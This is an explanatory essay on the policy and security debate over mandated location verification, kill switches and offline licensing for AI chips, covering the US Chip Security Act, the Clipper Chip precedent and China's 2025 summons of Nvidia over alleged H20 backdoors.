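# The backdoor objection to location verification and kill switches in AI chips

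## What would the proposed rules require of AI chips?

The backdoor objection is an argument against two proposed features of AI chips, the processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that data centres use to train and run AI models. Some US lawmakers and researchers want location verification, meaning any method of checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Some also want kill switches, which would stop chips from working for unauthorised users. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, objects that such features are backdoors, as do industry groups and some security experts. A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal security, usually without the user's knowledge or consent. The objectors expect backdoors to make the chips less secure and to make foreign buyers distrust them.

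The proposals grew out of export controls, the US rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods to certain countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the United States first applied them to AI chips in 2022 to restrict China's supply of the most advanced chips. One weakness of the controls is diversion, in which a legally exported chip reaches a user or country not authorised to have it. Often a shell company in a country outside the controls buys the chips and smugglers take them onward. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 100,000 GPUs were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office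 that runs the controls, had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

Nvidia long disputed that chip smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025 (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*), so it is unclear whether he knew when he spoke in Taipei. He gave senators no figure for the number of chips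 smuggled, and he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and had never knowingly diverted anything.

Huang said smuggled chips leave "from our customers' customers' customer," according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer under investigation, where computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before being set up. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections, and Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly went on the list in June 2025 and continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. If so, the inspections and the no-sale list gave Nvidia little control over chips that someone else had already bought.

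### The Chip Security Act

The main bill is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025 (S. 1705), and a bipartisan group of House members led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447, on 15 May. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the House text in its entry *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025).

That text identifies the chips by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes the Commerce Department uses to sort controlled goods: 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products, plus any successor or substantially similar codes. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require location verification on every such product before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on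 the date of enactment, but the bill doesn't specify which to use.

Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would also have to report promptly to the head of BIS if they obtain credible information of any of the following:

- the product is somewhere other than the place named in the licence application;
- it has gone to a different user;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location.

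This duty alone does not give the government a stream of location data, but a separate clause would let Commerce verify locations itself and keep a record of where each product is and who is using it.

The bill's second stage matters more for the backdoor debate. Within a year, Commerce would also have to study protection against tampering, ways of verifying what computations a chip is running ("workload verification"), and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The last of these comes close to a kill switch, a feature that lets someone other than the user disable the chip. If the Secretary found any of these mechanisms appropriate, the department would have to require them within two years of finishing the study. The study would have to consider whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities, but the May 2025 text did not rule out kill switches, so objectors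 had a basis for seeing them as a possibility.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, changed this considerably. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, would add a longer version to the annual defence bill. The main differences are as follows.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
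|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods the text accepts by name | None | On-site audits, owners' certifications, ping-based checks | Much the same |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | The final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks |
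| Further study | Tamper protection, workload verification, altering stolen chips, other methods | Tamper protection, other methods | Tamper protection, other methods |
| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the two later texts, a chip might need no new features. An auditor could visit the data centre and count the chips, or a company headquartered in the United States could certify that it still has all its chips, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them. Certification would suit an American cloud provider with data centres abroad. However, Commerce would choose the method, and the June 2026 amendment lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could therefore require electronic checks where it thinks the risk of diversion is high.

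The clause on kill switches appears in the July 2025 draft, the June 2026 amendment and Huizenga's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, drafted in August 2025 for the previous year's defence bill. Under the July wording, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to "require any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same clause says that the Act does not direct the Secretary to undermine the chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026, the wording had changed to "meaningfully undermine".

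Read literally, the clause keeps the Act from ordering a kill switch but does not stop the Commerce Department from requiring one, and the June 2026 amendment expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Still, it would be hard to argue from these later texts that Congress is mandating remote shutdown.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),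 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the mandates. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The committee's version was somewhat stricter than Huizenga's later amendment. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), said that the final rule "includes" a reporting duty, while the June text says "may include". Rehman, a blogger who wants a tougher law, also objects that "periodic" audits would give an owner time to move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive, though random visits would reduce that risk.

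The Chip Security Act was still a proposal on 5 December 2026. Its most likely route into law is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its version of that bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate version, and Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiators were expected to release a final text in December. On 5 December McGuire thought Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

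### How a ping limits the distance

An audit or a certificate asks nothing of the chip, so the backdoor objection bears mainly on the third method that the later texts name, ping-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The checks use landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. One check goes like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
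2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark server stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The elapsed time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge is random, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The reply also requires the secret key, so a smuggler cannot leave an ordinary computer near the landmark server to answer in the chip's place. That computer would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature.

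The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the formula is

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance, *v* the speed of the signal and *t* the round-trip time. Suppose that the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light covers 300,000 km in a second and so 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, and half of that is 1,500 km. The chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which brings the figure down to about 1,000 km. The first number is a physical limit. The second assumes that the message went by fibre the whole way, which is nearly always true on the internet, though someone with a radio link could cheat it a little.

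Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Cable detours, network congestion and the time the chip needs to compute its signature all lengthen *t*, and an owner can also hold the reply back on purpose. To look nearer, the chip would have to reply before the challenge reached it. If someone moved a chip licensed for a data centre in Singapore to Shanghai, roughly 3,800 km away, the round trip between a landmark server in Singapore and the chip would take at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 38 in fibre. No tampering with the network could reduce it to 10.

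A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may mean either smuggling or a bad connection. Deliberate delay would tend to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat this as a red flag. Similarly, the reports contemplated in the June 2026 amendment concern checks that "fail to confirm" that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, after reasonable time to repair the mechanism.

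Using several landmark servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each. Earlier research cited by AI Frontiers found that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. The system does not use GPS, which is easy to fake and often does not reach inside data centres. It would also give no access to the data on the chip, according to Burga, and would reveal only a rough location.

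A chip in a box, like those at Megaspeed, cannot answer a ping. A ping also cannot detect a Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be. McGuire notes that Commerce addressed renting separately in a rule of 16 November 2026, which also requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The method depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer pings from anywhere. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that on Nvidia's chips the key sits on the chip itself, where removing it would take highly specialised tools.

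Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, expected the feature to take Nvidia little work. The chips already have the hardware for communication, so new firmware (the low-level software that runs on a chip) would be enough.

### Location checks, kill switches and operating licences

A chip keeps working whatever the result of a ping check. People receive the result and may then investigate. The other features in this debate can stop the chip itself, and they differ in what triggers the stop.

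A kill switch disables a chip when the chip receives a command, so a smuggler may be able to defeat a simple kill switch by keeping the chip off the internet. With geofencing, the chip stops without a command when it detects that it is outside the permitted area or cannot show that it is inside. AI Frontiers treats geofencing as a separate step beyond location verification that may require more extensive changes to the chips to be secure.

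Under an operating licence, a chip runs only while it holds a valid permission, which the owner must renew from time to time. Without renewal, the chip stops or slows down. Disconnecting the chip from the network does not help a smuggler, because the licence still runs out. An honest owner whose renewal fails also loses the use of the chip, and whoever issues the licences has continuing power over every machine that depends on them.

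Foster told Reuters in early May 2025 that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from booting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored later that month, requires only the tracking. His wider plan explains why some opponents treat location checks as a first step towards boot restrictions.

### Two claims in one objection

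The backdoor objection combines a claim about security with a claim about trade. The security claim is that a mechanism for checking or disabling chips gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this claim about the May 2025 bill, including its location checks. Nvidia argued against kill switches and backdoors in general in an August 2025 blog post.

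The trade claim is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere, for instance from China's Huawei, if they think Washington can track their chips or turn them off. This claim could be true even if the security claim is false, because a sale depends on what the buyer believes. Nvidia had reason to worry about such beliefs in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet and data-security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls.

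## Do location checks and remote off switches make chips easier to attack?

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, made the company's security argument in August 2025, soon after the Chinese summons, in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He starts from the principle of defence in depth, which means putting several safeguards between an attacker and a system so that breaking one is not enough. A kill switch works against this because a single control stops the whole chip. Reber calls it a gift to hackers and hostile actors, who would have good reason to look for it. He argues that a switch in the hardware is a permanent flaw that the user cannot control. Nvidia's GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a sudden stop could hurt people.

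Supporters of kill switches sometimes point out that smartphone owners can find or wipe a lost phone remotely. Reber rejects the comparison because that software is optional and the phone's owner controls it. He likens a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale.

Most of this is convincing about kill switches, but whether a flaw would be permanent depends on the design. Reber himself mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws in processors that became public in 2018. Manufacturers reduced the danger with software and microcode updates, though the updates slowed the processors somewhat. More importantly, the post is about controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". It does not discuss location verification, and a ping check does not disable a GPU.

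In an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy about the May 2025 bill, Luke O'Grady argues that location checks alone could create security risks. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an attacker who learned to exploit the checks might also locate chips in American military and government systems. The attacker might even get in through the checks and disrupt or disable the chips. Old chips would keep any vulnerabilities after the rules changed, and security teams already struggle to maintain ageing equipment. O'Grady also expects the checks to need extra components, power and processing.

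That last drawback applies more to new hardware than to a ping, which only requires the chip to sign a short number now and then. The House committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, allowed mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical audits. A possible way in for attackers is a more serious worry, and both Reber and O'Grady cite evidence from the 1990s.

### The Clipper Chip

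In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a new encryption standard for telephones and computers. Its best-known product was the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. The chip would protect conversations from ordinary eavesdroppers but let the police listen when they had authorisation. It did this through key escrow, an arrangement in which the government keeps copies of the keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the system and its main weakness in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A protected conversation went like this:

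1. The two devices agree on a session key, an 80-bit secret that encrypts this conversation only.
2. The sender's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key, which the factory gave it. Two federal agencies hold copies of all the unit keys, half of each key per agency.
3. The chip packs the encrypted copy together with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It encrypts this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), with a key that all the chips share, and sends it along with the conversation.
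4. The receiver's chip decrypts nothing until it has received a LEAF with a valid checksum.
5. Police who intercept the LEAF read the serial number, obtain the two halves of the unit key and use them to recover the session key.

The weakness was in step 4. The receiver's chip does not know the sender's unit key, so it cannot tell whether the LEAF really contains the session key. It can only test the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a random package passes about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze had a prototype card with the same escrow functions, and he programmed a computer to feed it random packages until one passed. Each try took 38 milliseconds, which gives an average search of

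65,536 × 0.038 s ≈ 2,490 s ≈ 42 minutes.

Making a forgery took too long for a phone call but was tolerable for email or stored files. Blaze calculated that 60 cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. The receiver's chip would accept the forgery, but police who opened it would find random bits instead of the session key.

O'Grady writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", but Blaze's paper contradicts this. None of his methods let an attacker read encrypted messages. They let users keep the strong encryption while shutting the government out, which Blaze thought made users somewhat safer because it removed the LEAF as a point of attack. NIST, the US standards agency, quoted him on this in the government's defence in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. His finding is therefore a better precedent for smugglers fooling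 a location check than for hackers exploiting one.

Other parts of the Clipper story support the objectors. Blaze wrote in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. Anyone who stole it could have decrypted whatever they intercepted. He also thought key escrow would have failed even with a sounder design, partly because it required costly hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

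The 1994 paper also describes a fix that would have created another weakness. The chips could have been designed to destroy themselves after too many invalid LEAFs, which would have stopped the guessing. But then an outsider could have destroyed a chip by injecting noise into the line. Geofencing could have the same weakness. If a chip stops whenever it cannot confirm its location, an attacker could disable it by cutting its connection.

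### What a signed reply exposes

In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, responds to the Clipper comparison. Clipper needed special hardware, and its escrow system existed to open private messages. A ping check can be added through a software update, and the reply contains nothing about the models or data on the chip. It also doesn't need a database of secret keys like Clipper's. With ordinary digital signatures, the server holds only each chip's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

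Advocates also told AI Frontiers that consumer devices such as iPhones already have similar features. This comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because an owner can also remotely disable a stolen iPhone.

The researchers' reply seems right about data and control. The exchange consists of a random number and a signature, and neither can make a chip stop or hand over files. Bugs are harder to rule out. Any code that accepts outside messages may contain a mistake, and a mistake in firmware can do a lot of damage because firmware runs beneath the operating system. The CAIS Action Fund claims only that the checks add no new *hardware* vulnerabilities. Still, the extra code should be small, and Nvidia could patch it. Nvidia's recent chips also already have remote attestation, which lets a chip prove its configuration to a distant computer, so attackers could probe a signing service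 even if Congress never required location checks.

Being able to patch firmware is also a risk, because a company could use an update to add an off switch. But Nvidia can already update its chips' firmware, with or without location checks.

The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Reber against his own company as saying that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. Reber wrote "optional software features", and the quotation omits "optional". A check that US law requires is not optional for the buyer, so on this point Reber's distinction counts against location checks too. However, this argument is about consent, and making a check compulsory does not make its code easier to attack.

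### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise described the comparison to Emily Tavenner in the October 2026 interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* It covered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation, including GPS and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

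"Security" has two meanings in this debate. Nvidia worries about outsiders who harm the chip's owner, while researchers who compare location methods often worry about owners who cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the second meaning when it calls for methods that withstand adversaries with a strong motive to fake a chip's location. A method can do well in one sense and badly in the other, as Clipper did when it protected its users' messages but failed to stop them from getting around its controls.

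A company could cheat a video check by staging the scene or generating the footage with AI, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Physical inspections can fail too. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers already shipped to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica could not have answered a ping, because it would not have had the chip's key.

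CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET therefore prefers pings for routine checks and inspections for following up leads. It describes the cost of location verification as feasible "but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination and rate ping checks as highly effective and not invasive.

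Despite this ranking, CSET believes that location checks have significant shortcomings, which had received too little attention. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays Tech Times' account of the study. A ping therefore cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

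Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its stored key, so Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead. The prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Under CSET's proposal, companies could at first use any method that meets the four criteria, and BIS could impose a particular one after a trial period. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia's, which earns money from a chip wherever it ends up.

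Centralisation would make it harder for owners to drop out of the system, but it would also bring back a mild form of Clipper's database problem, because one register would record the locations of a great many AI chips. A thief might learn more from the register than from the pings, since a ping only places a chip within a circle many miles wide, while the register would presumably give the address where the chip is meant to be.

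### What an attacker would gain

Attackers who took over the servers of a location system could copy the register and falsify reports. They might hide smuggled chips, or report an honest customer's chips as missing. That customer would face an investigation, and perhaps a delay to its next purchase, until an inspector visited and counted the chips, but the chips would keep running. A bug in the added code that let attackers run commands on the chips themselves would be worse. It could do as much harm as a kill switch, though attackers would first have to find it, and Nvidia could fix it once it was discovered.

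With a kill switch, attackers would not need to find their own way to shut down chips. If they stole the key that authorises shutdown commands, or bribed someone with access to it, they could send a command that the chips would accept as genuine. A single theft could stop every chip that the command reaches, and a patch would come too late to prevent the first shutdown. O'Grady adds that people could die if hospitals or infrastructure operators had no adequate backup. Reber's phrase "single point of failure" accurately describes this kind of kill switch, but not a system whose failure leaves the chips running.

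### Licences renewed offline

Operating licences control chips without a shutdown command, and with offline licensing the chip does not need a network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of work, measured for example in operations or memory transfers. Staff could carry the next licence to the machine by hand, so an outsider would have no connection to the chip.

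An attacker who stole the key for issuing licences could give licences to smugglers, but this would not switch any chips off. To stop chips, the attacker would have to block renewals, which works slowly. Suppose each licence lasts about 90 days of normal use and licences expire on different dates. If renewals stopped, about one chip in 90 would shut down each day, and the issuer would have some weeks to restore the service before most chips were down. The disadvantage is that a smuggled chip could also run for up to 90 days. Shorter licences would stop smuggled chips sooner but leave honest owners less time in an emergency.

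None of this protects a chip's owner from whoever issues the licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends offline licensing because governments could use it to halt AI development after the chips are in place.

Several of these designs date from 2024. That January, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) each published proposals for controls on the chip. By the account of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes them, RAND's included offline licences and also "fixed-set" controls, which limit the other chips with which a chip can communicate. In April James Petrie proposed a minimal kind of offline licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). He thought that existing chips could support it within a year, through a firmware update, if they had three security features:

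- firmware verification, so that the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has approved;
- rollback protection, so that the owner cannot reinstall an older version without the licence check;
- secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so that the chip can remember which licences it has used.

Petrie thought, based on public documents, that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have all three. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough, so the scheme might need new chips.

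*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up to Petrie's design, moves the off switch into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of independent "security blocks", so a thief could no longer unlock it by defeating one component. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add fewer than 400 million, at most about 0.5% of the roughly 80 billion in an H100. This would make the off switch much harder to remove, but it would also make a mistake in the blocks much harder to correct, so Reber's complaint about permanent flaws applies fully here. The manufacturer can repair firmware, but a determined owner may be able to bypass it.

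Congress has adopted none of these designs. By June 2025, CNAS (2025) was recommending a milder measure, software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China.

### From location checks to kill switches

Opponents fear that location checks would lead to kill switches. O'Grady cites the 2024 proposals as a reason to expect that policymakers might require kill switches, and some supporters of location checks have given him further reason to expect this. IAPS wrote that regulators might in future remotely lock or throttle chips in restricted places, once the chips had the necessary mechanisms. Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting. A location system would also provide much of what a licensing system needs, including a register of chips, a verified key for each one and an organisation that checks on them regularly.

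The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes means only that the Act does not require them. A better answer is that firmware for ping checks contains no instruction to stop a chip. To add one, the government would have to issue a new requirement, Nvidia would have to write the code, and owners would have to install it or buy new chips. Opponents could resist at each step, though having a register and servers already in place would make the first step easier for the government.

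## What did China accuse Nvidia of, and what evidence did it give?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced the summons on its website on 31 July 2025. A full English translation of its short statement appears in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator began by stating that serious security problems with Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It then gave two grounds:

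- US lawmakers had called for advanced chips exported from the United States to include tracking and location features;
- US experts in AI, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature".

The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chips sold in China and to submit supporting materials.

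Neither ground is a finding about the H20. The first is about the Chip Security Act, a proposal that had not advanced since May. The second is about technology that Nvidia was said to have developed, but a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular chip. The CAC did not identify a flaw in the H20, an affected component or an incident.

Some press reports did not preserve this distinction. The official English report from the Xinhua news agency, published in China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), stayed close to the Chinese wording and said the technologies "have matured". But *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking", which is a stronger claim than the CAC made because it is about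 what is on the chips.

### The legal basis

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant provisions as Articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively. These articles let officials summon a company once they have discovered significant risks in its networks, data processing or handling of personal information. The summons therefore implied that officials had discovered such a risk, but the statement did not describe one.

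A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. If Nvidia had failed to fix a security defect, the Cybersecurity Law allowed a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible sum for a company of its size. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat, because it could have kept the H20 out of government agencies and state-owned enterprises. The CAC had opened such a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Operators of critical infrastructure had to drop Micron's products, and many companies not covered by the ban also became wary of them. No review of Nvidia had begun at the time of the summons.

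### Why July 2025?

Nvidia had sold the H20 in China since late 2023, apart from a break that began in April 2025, when the Trump administration blocked sales. The administration lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that the government explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" must have encouraged the suspicion that the chips already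 had such features. US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm for trade talks a few days before the summons.

### Who were the experts?

The CAC has not said where its concern came from. *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) mentions the concern alongside a Reuters report of 5 May on a bill that Representative Bill Foster was then planning. The report seems a plausible origin, because Foster's plan combined tracking with a block on booting unlicensed chips, the same two functions that the CAC attributed to Nvidia. When he introduced the Chip Security Act with Huizenga, Foster said that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

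The 2024 design proposals from CNAS, RAND and Petrie are another possibility. Petrie judged that the H100 appeared to have the security features needed for offline licensing. That is close to the CAC's claim, since the H20 is a weaker chip from the same Nvidia generation, Hopper.

But those features only protect a chip against tampering, and Petrie's scheme still needed a firmware update to make a chip stop working without a licence. It is fair to call the parts "mature", and perhaps tracking too, but that doesn't mean anyone could already shut down an H20 remotely.

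The CAC could have made a better argument from the same facts, that Washington might one day make Nvidia add an off switch through a firmware update. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), an analysis based on a briefing for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that the regulator had a similar concern. Sources close to the CAC told Chen that it wanted to show concern that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. That is a reasonable worry about depending on a foreign supplier, but it is different from claiming that chips already sold contain a backdoor.

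### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia told the Associated Press the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", and it gave the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* much the same reply. The wording covers a kill switch but does not mention tracking. Reber's blog post followed in August. According to Samaa TV, Nvidia repeated the denial on 10 August after a new attack in Chinese state media.

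Nvidia had given assurances, but the CAC had asked for supporting materials. It is hard to prove that a chip has no hidden function. Nvidia could show inspectors its firmware and design documents, but the inspectors would still have to trust that the chips on sale matched the documents. A regulator could therefore keep rejecting Nvidia's evidence as insufficient almost indefinitely if it wanted to.

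Later Chinese criticism did not supply the missing detail. On 8 August, a week after the CAC demanded an explanation of the alleged backdoor, MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) described an analysis by Chinese cybersecurity specialists in a state-affiliated outlet. The specialists warned of "potential" surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development, and called for stronger reviews to detect backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips.

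### From the H20 to the H200

*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, criticised the chips in early August. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 unsafe. It also made two complaints unrelated to backdoors, that the chip was neither environmentally friendly nor advanced, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025)).

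By then the authorities were already discouraging companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on 12 August, cited people who said that a range of companies had received official notices over several weeks. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Chen had expected H20 sales to the big internet companies to stay strong, and had noted that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 of the chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, but within two weeks the notices made that forecast look doubtful.

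After a summit with Xi Jinping later in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began to consider export applications case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese companies would probably have rushed to buy it if they had been free to.

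*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported on 9 July that Beijing had restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips for months as part of its drive for technological self-sufficiency. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

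By then the policy was loosening a little. The government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that their US licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 each, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

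On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive that month, said that the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion.

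Reuters had reported earlier in November that around 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure, which would come to $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

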